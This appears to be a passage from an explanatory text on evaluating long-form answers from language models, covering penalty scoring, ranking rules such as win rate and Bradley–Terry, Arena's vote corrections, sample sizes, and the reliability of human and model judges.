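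The negative points in a rubric work the same way. In the graphite-epoxy rubric, a correct explanation of how manufacturers shape ceramics earns 4 points and a false statement loses 6. A system should therefore include its explanation only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. Without the penalty, it should always include the explanation. Raising negative scores to 0 partly restores the incentive to guess, because further errors can't lower the final score of an answer that is already at or below 0.

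For some questions, declining is the best answer. In one conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues describe, a user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. The rubric gives 5 points for expressing uncertainty and 5 for recommending professional advice. DR. INFO received all 10 points for replying that it could not give a diagnosis and recommending that the user see a professional.

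When a request is refused, evaluators may also use another model's answer. In the HealthBench Professional test, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 when Claude Fable 5.1's provider refused a request. The resulting score of 58.1% therefore measures what a user would get from both models together, rather than from Fable 5.1 alone.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers to 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points, so a system that declines every question gets 0.

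At the launch in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. The firm keeps some questions private, and 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If the models had memorised the public questions, their public scores should have been higher.

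The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions not answered correctly where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses, but a model that knew nothing and always declined would have a rate of 0.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 67%. Its score was 43, so about 24% of its answers must have been wrong and about 9% counted as neither. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. A penalty of 1 leaves room for this, because answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 67 − 3 × 24 = −5, slightly worse than declining every question, although a model told about the higher penalty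 might have declined more often.

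## How are systems ranked from their scores?

Once an evaluator has scored every answer, the simplest way to rank the systems is by average score. The evaluator can also count how often each system beats the others, or fit a statistical model to the results of pairwise comparisons. These methods can produce different rankings from the same answers.

Suppose systems A and B answer five questions:

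| System | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

B has the higher average, but A has the higher score on three of the five questions. A system's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons with other systems that it wins. A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The average puts B first because B's two leads of 0.2 add up to more than A's three leads of 0.1, whereas the win rate counts every lead equally, whatever its size.

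The win rate ignores the size of score differences, which helps when scores on different questions are not comparable. Questions with widely varying scores dominate an average, just as criteria with widely varying scores dominate a combined score. But if the scores are comparable, the win rate loses useful information, because a system that is slightly better on most questions can beat one that avoids very low scores.

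### The Bradley–Terry model

Sometimes there are no scores at all, only votes from people who saw two answers and picked the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, turns such votes into a ranking. It gives each system a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y))

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. For example, suppose X beats Y in 20 of 30 votes and Y beats Z in 30 of 40, but nobody compares X with Z. Strengths of 6 for X, 3 for Y and 1 for Z fit these votes exactly, since 6/(6+3) = 20/30 and 3/(3+1) = 30/40. The model also predicts that X would beat Z in 6/7 of votes, or about 86%. Because it can make such predictions, the model is practical for large contests, where many pairs of systems are seldom or never compared.

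The prediction assumes that one number can describe each system. If Z is good at the questions X is bad at, X may win far less than 86% of the time.

### How a new system can change the order of two others

A third system, C, scores 0.6 on all five questions. B beats C on every question, while A beats both on the first three and loses to both on the last two.

| Win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
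| First three questions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Last two questions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All five | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B now leads, although the answers from A and B are unchanged. C loses to B on every question and to A on only three, so adding C helps B more than A. The points method that Wong and Goh used has the same weakness, because its totals also depend on which other systems are included.

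C behaves like a slightly worse copy of B, so B's developer could enter such a copy on purpose. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Perlitz and colleagues described in 2024 how a developer can raise a model's win rate by adding many models that are almost as good.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem as the win rate, because it also ranks systems by their total number of wins when all pairs meet equally often. If each question counts as one vote per pair, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. With A's strength set at 1, the best fit gives B a strength of about 1.36 and C about 0.29. B ranks first, and the model gives A a 42% chance of beating B, even though A won three of their five comparisons.

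Adding a system can also reverse the order of two others in real tests. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models on many tasks. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of 57 subjects.

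Evaluators can measure how often adding a system changes the ranking of their own systems. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) starts with a leaderboard of two randomly chosen systems, adds the others one at a time, and counts the additions that change the ranking.

### Which rules avoid this, and at what cost?

Average scores avoid the problem because C's answers do not affect the averages of A and B. But the evaluator then has to treat a gap of 0.1 as equally important on every question, and a few unusual questions can decide the result.

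Another rule, *pairwise majority*, ranks one system above another if it wins more of their direct comparisons. A beats B by 3 to 2 whether or not C takes part. But this rule can fail to produce a ranking at all. In HELM's test on formal logic, three models finished in these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
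| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to another, so none ranks first. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

No rule that uses only rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more alternatives, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

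- It produces a consistent ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If every individual ranking puts one alternative above another, so does the result.
- No single individual ranking always decides the result.
- The order of two alternatives depends only on how the individual rankings order those two.

The win rate violates the last condition, and pairwise majority violates the first. The theorem doesn't apply to average scores because they use the size of the score differences between systems as well as the order.

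An evaluator can still use pairwise majority safely if the individual rankings follow certain patterns. In one pattern, the evaluator can line up the models so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, if the models are lined up from small to large, the smallest might rank first on speed and the largest on accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM and found this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of them, so it is worth checking for but can't be assumed.

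The win rate is harder to rig, which partly makes up for its instability. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a test a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it in first place. They did this for each model in two large tests, one with 57 subjects and the other with 24 tasks. The table gives the median number needed.

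| Ranking rule | 57 subjects, 22 models | 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

This may be because it is harder to catch the leader on win rate than on average score. If the leader averages 0.7 and another model 0.4, the other model can draw level with perfect scores on half of the tasks. But a leader often has a win rate of about 0.95, and a model with a win rate of 0.5 would have to come first on 90% of the tasks to match that.

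Whether to rank systems by average score or win rate depends on which threat is more serious. Average scores are safer if systems join and leave often and the scores are comparable. The win rate is safer if developers may have trained on some of the questions but cannot enter copies of their own systems. HELM switched from win rates to average scores in 2025.

### How public arenas rank chatbots

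The best-known public arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena reveals the names after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in them.

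Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the logarithm of each system's strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant, so that the scores look like chess ratings. A system with a 400-point lead has odds of about 10 to 1 of winning, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the time.

The basic model does not allow for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts a win as two matches with the same winner, and a tie as one win and one loss. A tie therefore pulls the two scores closer together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead builds ties into the model. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, but only if the user chose one of the two answers, so these votes include no ties.

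New models have fewer votes than old ones, which can distort the ranking. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four rating systems. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when all models had been compared about the same number of times, and could otherwise make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to frequent pairings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this makes the ranking fairer but widens the margins of error.

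Voters also seem to like long, neatly formatted answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe how Arena corrects for this. They add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, almost as if length were another competitor:

length difference = (length of answer 1 − length of answer 2) / (length of answer 1 + length of answer 2)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes a gap of 20 words matter more between short answers. The result is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. (Arena counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The program then estimates each model's strength and the effect of length on the votes at the same time. It treats the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in the same way.

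The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length mattered most. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version of the analysis, the estimated effect of length was about eight times that of headings.

This correction can also penalize good answers. A comparison that covers all three materials will usually be longer than one that leaves out ceramics, and voters may prefer it because it is more complete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may increase together, as when an answer to a reasoning question shows its steps. Vote counts alone cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. The effect of style also varies with the task, so in August 2025 Arena made uncorrected scores the default for models that search the web.

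Arena now also estimates and removes two other biases in the votes from ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

No such correction can deal with developers who choose which results to publish. Arena lets companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that this distorts the ranking, because a company can release only the version with the best score, which may be partly due to luck. Arena replied that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive. Eleven points correspond to winning about 51.6% of comparisons with an equal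 rival, a small advantage that can still decide the order of nearly tied models. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, Arena marks a score based on private testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in.

### How many questions are enough?

A system can lead by luck because the test happened to include questions that suited it. The classic study of this problem in question answering is *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003), which examined the 2002 TREC contest. Each system gave one answer to each of 500 factoid questions and listed its answers from most to least confident. The score rewarded systems for putting their correct answers near the top:

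score = average, over every position *i* in the list, of (correct answers in the first *i* positions) / *i*

A system with two correct answers out of three scores 0.89 if the wrong one comes last, but 0.39 if it comes first. One system in the contest outranked another that had answered 19 more questions correctly.

To find out how large a lead had to be to be reliable, Voorhees drew two random, non-overlapping sets of questions and ranked the systems on each. Voorhees counted an error whenever two systems ranked in opposite orders on the two sets. Voorhees repeated this ten times for each set size up to 250 questions and recorded the error rate for leads of different sizes. The sets could not be larger because only 500 questions were available, so Voorhees fitted curves to the results and extended them to 500.

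With 500 questions, a lead of 0.05 had an error rate of about 8%, meaning that if the contest were repeated with different sets of 500 questions, the order would reverse about eight times in 100. The lead had to be at least 0.07 to bring the error rate below 5%. By that standard, the teams in third to fifth place were tied, as were those in sixth to tenth. Differences between human assessors also changed the order of some systems, but only where the scores were less than 0.07 apart.

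The figure of 0.07 applies to that contest and that score, in which a few answers near the top of the list carry a lot of weight. For plain right-or-wrong marks, statistics offers a simple approximation. If two systems answer the same *n* questions and get different marks on a share *d* of them, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about

2 × √(d / n)

A lead larger than this would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. The table assumes that the systems get different marks on 20% of the questions.

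| Questions | Smallest lead that means something |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 0.01 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask and independent of each other. Ten questions about the same article provide less information than ten about different articles.

### Shared ranks

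An evaluator can show uncertainty by giving each score a *confidence interval*, a range that probably contains the score the system would get with unlimited questions or votes. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the range of places a model might deserve. The best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Here is an invented example:

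| Model | Score | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1500 | 1490–1510 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Y | 1492 | 1484–1500 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Z | 1483 | 1478–1488 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this rule X and Z are tied because both could be second, even though X's whole interval is above Z's. Scores and intervals are therefore more useful than rank spreads for comparing two particular models. The best evidence is an interval for the difference between their scores, which can show a clear lead even when the separate intervals overlap slightly.

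Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. They don't show whether the voters resemble the people who will use the system, or whether voters can recognise a false answer.

### How few votes can change the leader?

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different competitor in first place. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model without them to confirm the change. For comparison, they tested basketball results.

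| Source of comparisons | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from web searches) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, with human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, the two votes were surprising defeats of one version of GPT-4 by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it would have ranked above another version of GPT-4. Surprising results have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat lowers its score nearly twice as much as a defeat by an equally strong model would.

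Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would be very unlikely to change the leader. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so readers should not have cared which came first. MT-bench's ranking was less sensitive to removing votes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would have made its ranking less sensitive too.

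Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat. Earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Arena has since added a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns.

### When a ranking is the wrong product

More votes or questions will not make an overall ranking more useful if systems are good at different things. Suppose that the first three questions in the example were factoid questions and the last two asked for explanations. A scores 0.8 on factoid questions and 0.5 on explanations, and B scores 0.7 on both. B has the higher average in this test, where 60% of the questions are factoid, but A would have the higher average if more than two-thirds were. An overall ranking would mostly reflect the mix of questions, and a larger test with the same mix would only make the evaluator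 more confident in it. It would be more useful to recommend A for factoid questions and B for explanations.

An evaluator can check for this by ranking the systems separately on each kind of question. If the order stays the same, one ranking is enough. If it changes by more than the margin of error, the evaluator should publish the separate rankings and give an overall ranking only for a stated mix of questions. Arena has published separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, since November 2025.

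Ranking systems separately for each subject requires a larger test. If an evaluator divides 500 questions equally among eight subjects, each has about 62, and the smallest meaningful lead rises from 0.04 to about 0.11. Many real differences between systems are smaller than that, so the evaluator has to collect enough questions for each subject from the start.

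## Can people and language models judge long answers reliably?

Every method so far relies on a judge to decide whether an answer contains a nugget, whether a source supports a claim, or which of two answers is better. If judges disagree, the score depends on the judge as well as the answer.

Voorhees and Tice studied disagreement between assessors at TREC-8, the 1999 TREC contest, where three assessors independently marked the responses to factoid questions. The assessors sometimes disagreed, for example over how complete a name or how exact a date had to be, but a single assessor's marks ranked the systems in almost the same order as the official marks did (an average tau of 0.956). A strict assessor lowers every system's score, so the order changes little.

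Longer answers leave more room for disagreement. When two assessors judged definitions in Voorhees's 2003 trial, their overall marks ranked the systems less consistently than their nugget scores did. Two people are even less likely to agree about a single long answer than about how systems rank.

### Experts who disagree

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. For each judgment, an expert read a Reddit question and two answers, chose the better answer and explained why. Reddit users wrote both answers in some pairs, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote one of the answers in the others. Each judgment took 15 to 30 minutes, and the 260 judgments cost $845 in total.

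In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement between experts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. If experts chose each answer about half the time, two experts chose the same answer in about 70% of cases in economics and 82% in history.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to experts valuing different qualities, rather than to mistakes. For example, one question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. One expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that described a single theory, and said that both had left out genetics. Another expert could reasonably have preferred the rejected answer because it admitted that the matter was unsettled. Two judges can agree that one answer is more complete and the other more careful, and still disagree about which is better. Xu and colleagues therefore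 recommend scoring qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy separately.

They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers from an earlier system, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers cared more about conciseness and specific details, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups judged answers to different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

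Experts have not found recent systems easier to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts ranked long research reports from six systems, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's. They ranked three reports at a time by their own preferences, and their agreement was 55.0%.

### What a million preferences reward

Hiring experts is too expensive for a very large dataset. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) instead collected 1.3 million existing preferences between pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions. A small part comes from Chatbot Arena and Xu and colleagues' dataset. The rest comes from SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

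SHP-2 contains preferences inferred from readers' votes, not from direct comparisons of answers. Answer A is labelled as preferred to answer B if A appeared later but still received a higher score. This is sensible because a later answer has had less time to collect votes, but the votes may reflect wit or popularity as much as quality.

Jahan and colleagues also had to remove requests that did not need a long answer. Five annotators helped them define a long-form question, and a language model then applied the definition to about 900,000 requests. The annotators' agreement was moderate to substantial (0.65 in one round and 0.55 in a harder one, where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures measure agreement on which questions to include, not whether people would prefer the same answers.

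To find out which qualities predict a preference, Jahan and colleagues used programs to score a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine features. They then fitted a formula that multiplies the difference between the two answers on each feature by a weight. With *d* as the sum of these products,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The last column of the table gives the result of this formula for an answer that scores one point higher on one feature and the same on the rest. Most features use a 1-to-5 scale.

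| Feature | Weight | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | 64% |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | 54% |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 52% |
| Factual accuracy | 0.05 | 51% |
| Relevance | −0.31 | 42% |

The negative weight on relevance does not show that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance without pleasing readers. Relevance may also overlap with other features, as it did with completeness in Cambazoglu and colleagues' study. In that case, the weight describes only the difference relevance makes between answers that are equally complete and coherent.

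Factual accuracy had almost no effect on votes, although Xu and colleagues' experts mentioned it more often than anything else. Most voters on a public forum cannot check an answer about biology or law. The program that scored accuracy may also have missed errors. Either way, an evaluator should not treat popular votes as evidence that an answer is true.

The formula predicted the preferred answer in 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, reached 69.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout scored about the same as the formula. With about 1,400 test pairs, a gap of one percentage point is too small to show a clear difference. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine features raised its score only to 69.8%.

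No judge could reach 100% on this test, because people disagree. Suppose each person shares the majority's view on a fraction *q* of pairs. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 75% of the time, as Xu and colleagues' physicists roughly did, *q* is about 0.85. Even a judge that always chose the majority's preference would then match only about 85% of individual choices.

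### Grading one answer, comparing two, ranking several

A model judge can grade one answer at a time, compare two, or rank several together. Grading one at a time takes the least work when there are many systems, and evaluators can add a new system without changing earlier grades. But a judge may give many answers the same grade, which leaves them unranked relative to each other.

Comparing two answers makes small differences easier to see. However, comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per question, or 380 if each pair is shown in both orders. Ranking several answers takes only one request, but the judge has to read them all together, and four surveys of a scientific field can come to 115,000 tokens.

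*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 cases labeled by human annotators, most of them trained in the subject. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of model judges.

Seven models served as judges: Qwen3-32B (with and without a reasoning step before the verdict), Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, now exist and may do better.

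Accuracy here is usually the share of pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the annotators. For final answers, it is the share that the judge correctly marked right or wrong. The table averages accuracy over the eight set-ups. The judge always received the task and the text, and sometimes also a rubric or a reference such as an expert's report.

| Task | Cases | No help | Rubric | Reference |
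|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 200 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports with tables and figures | 640 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 41 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 41 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 526 | 58% | 58% | – |
| Checking a final answer | 316 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 180 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

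Chen and colleagues use 50% as their baseline for random guessing, which fits only tasks where ties are impossible, such as creative writing. On several other tasks, the judge can also call a tie, which counts as correct only if the annotators did too. A judge guessing among three equally likely verdicts would be right a third of the time.

Ties help explain the judge's low accuracy on reports with tables and figures. If annotators give two reports 7.4 and 7.6 and the judge gives both an 8, the tie counts as an error. Without help, GPT-4o-mini put only 35% of pairs of these reports in the right order, but its ranking had a tau of 0.29 with the annotators' ranking, which is clearly better than chance.

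References raised accuracy by 27 percentage points when the judge had to check a final answer, because the reference contained the correct answer. Across the other tasks that had references, the average gain was only about 2 points. A reference report shows one good way to answer, but the judge still has to decide whether a different report is as good.

Rubrics helped most with research reports, where they listed the qualities the experts had scored. On plain-text reports, the judges' 71% may be close to the best possible, since agreement among the experts was 68%, though the two figures may be calculated differently. For survey content, a rubric made the judges less accurate. On average, adding both a rubric and a reference was slightly worse than adding a reference alone.

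The judges also differed widely. The accuracy columns in the next table exclude creative writing because it had no references. The last column shows how often a judge reversed its preference between two pieces of creative writing when the pieces swapped order.

| Judge | No help | Reference | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 67.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 66.5% | 62.0% |
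| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 65.0% | 17.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 53.5% | 59.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 47.4% | 54.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 47.4% | 78.7% |

A judge's average score may not show how well it does on a particular task. GPT-5.2 was the best judge of final answers without a reference, at 71%. But when it used a rubric to rank surveys by content, its ranking had a tau of −0.29 with the experts', so it tended to reverse their order. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on the task it will do.

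Some of the errors were missing grades. A few judges could not fit the text, the rubric and the reference into their input, or refused to grade reports on criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted these failures as wrong, which makes sense for anyone choosing a judge, because a missing grade is no more useful than a wrong one.

Judging accuracy fell as texts got longer for survey structure, final answers, and reports with tables and figures, but not for creative writing.

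### Position, length and a model's own style

GPT-4o-mini reversed its preference in more than three-quarters of the creative writing pairs when the two answers swapped places. In each of those pairs, it chose the answer in the same position both times. An evaluator can detect this problem by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

Chen and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, so a reversal counts as half right. That is how DeepSeek-V4-Flash could reverse 62% of its preferences and still have an accuracy of 58%. If it never declared a tie, it was right on about 72% of the pairs it did not reverse. Kimi-K2.6 reversed far fewer but was right on only about 57% of the rest, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. The verdicts left after discarding reversals can be more reliable, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash most pairs would have no verdict.

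Comparing overall accuracy in the two answer orders is a weaker check, because new mistakes can replace old ones and leave accuracy unchanged. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers, the accuracy of their three judges changed by at most 2 percentage points, but many verdicts could still have changed.

Language model judges can also favour longer answers. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 of the test pairs, choosing the longer answer in 248 and the shorter one in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern (248 and 184), while Llama 4 Scout was closer to even (232 and 199).

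A long text can also distract a judge from the question. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general matters such as how to use the software, with only a few sentences on the uncertain direction. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A rubric item on whether the report solves the user's actual problem might have prevented this.

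A model may also score text written in its own style too highly. Li and colleagues warn that scores can be too high when the same model writes and grades an answer. This can happen by accident if a developer and an evaluator use the same model or similar prompts. An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family, or several judges from different companies, as some public tests do.

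Small changes to an answer's text can also affect how a model judges it. When Jahan and colleagues altered individual characters in the answers while keeping them readable, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by about a tenth. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by less than 3%. The researchers assumed that these changes would not affect people's preferences, but a human reader might also mark an answer down for spelling.

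A judge can contradict itself even when the answers stay the same, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's preferences formed such a cycle in 4.7% of the sets of three answers that could reveal one, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When preferences form a cycle, the answer chosen as the best of the three depends on which pair the judge compares first.

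### Reliable rankings from unreliable grades

TREC's RAG contest provides the best evidence on whether a program can replace assessors in nugget scoring. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared how a program and human assessors ranked 45 entries. The program used GPT-4o to write the nuggets and find them in the answers. The assessors matched nuggets to answers by hand, using either the program's nuggets after editing them or nuggets they had written themselves.

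The table shows the tau between the program's scores and the assessors' scores for strict vital recall, which is the share of essential nuggets that an answer fully supports.

| How assessors obtained the nuggets | Questions | Tau for whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the program's list | 36 | 0.887 |
| Wrote the list themselves | 20 | 0.727 |

(Li and colleagues quote 0.87 for the 2024 contest.) Part of the difference between the rows comes from the number of questions. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited lists, tau fell to 0.826. The rest may come from the editing, because an assessor who starts with the program's list is likely to keep some of its choices.

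Agreement was much lower when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the entries separately for each question. The average tau was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the nugget list and the measure. A tau of 0.36 means that, ignoring ties, the program and the assessors ordered about one in three pairs of answers differently.

The grades can differ widely, as they did for one answer about African rulers' part in the slave trade. Of five nuggets from the program's own list, four were vital, and the program found full support for two of those, a score of 2/4. Of five nuggets from the edited list, only one was vital, and the assessor found it in the answer, a score of 1/1. If okay nuggets counted too, the program's score would be higher than the assessor's, at 2/5 compared with 1/5.

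The 2025 contest had a similar pattern. In the scores Upadhyay and colleagues published for the 20 entries judged by hand, the fully automatic ranking and the assessors' ranking have a tau of about 0.82. They report more scatter for single questions but give no figure in the text. When assessors edited the nuggets and a model only matched them to the answers, tau was slightly higher, about 0.84.

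### Why averages can agree when grades do not

Random errors partly cancel out when an evaluator averages the scores of many answers. Suppose one system is better than another by 0.10 on every question, and the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows how often the judge would rank the two systems correctly.

| Questions | Right order |
|---|---|
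| 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 36 | 98% |

The judge is no better at grading an answer in the last row than in the first. It simply has more answers to average.

A constant error does not cancel out, but it does not change the ranking if it affects every system equally. In 2025, GPT-4.1 matched answers against the edited nuggets and scored all 20 entries higher than the assessors did, by an average of 0.09. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. It found full support for 27% of the edited nuggets, while the assessors found it for 36%. A recall of 0.40 from one judge may therefore indicate a less complete answer than a recall of 0.35 from another.

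Averaging over questions cannot correct an error that favours particular systems. In 2025, one entry scored 0.30 with the assessors and 0.46 with GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of three entries that the assessors had ranked above it. If GPT-4.1 gives that system's answers higher scores because of a trait such as their length or style, adding questions will only make the wrong order look more certain.

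Tau can also overstate how well a judge makes the decisions that matter most, those between the best systems. Almost any judge can tell a very good system from a very bad one, and every such pair raises tau. Li and colleagues describe an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which tau between human and automatic assessments was 0.89 for all 75 systems but 0.51 for the top 20. In the 2025 nugget scores, tau falls from about 0.82 for all 20 entries to about 0.66 for the ten that assessors ranked highest.

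An evaluator can use a tested model judge to compare systems that differ clearly over many questions, for example to check whether a large change has helped. When choosing between the best few systems, evaluators should have people judge the answers to enough questions to tell those systems apart. They should name the judge when they publish a score, because another judge might give a very different one.

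The same judge is unreliable for scoring a single answer. A developer who wants to know why one answer failed, or a company that wants to block bad answers before users see them, cannot rely on averages over many answers. Pradeep and colleagues call their own program inadequate for debugging individual answers.

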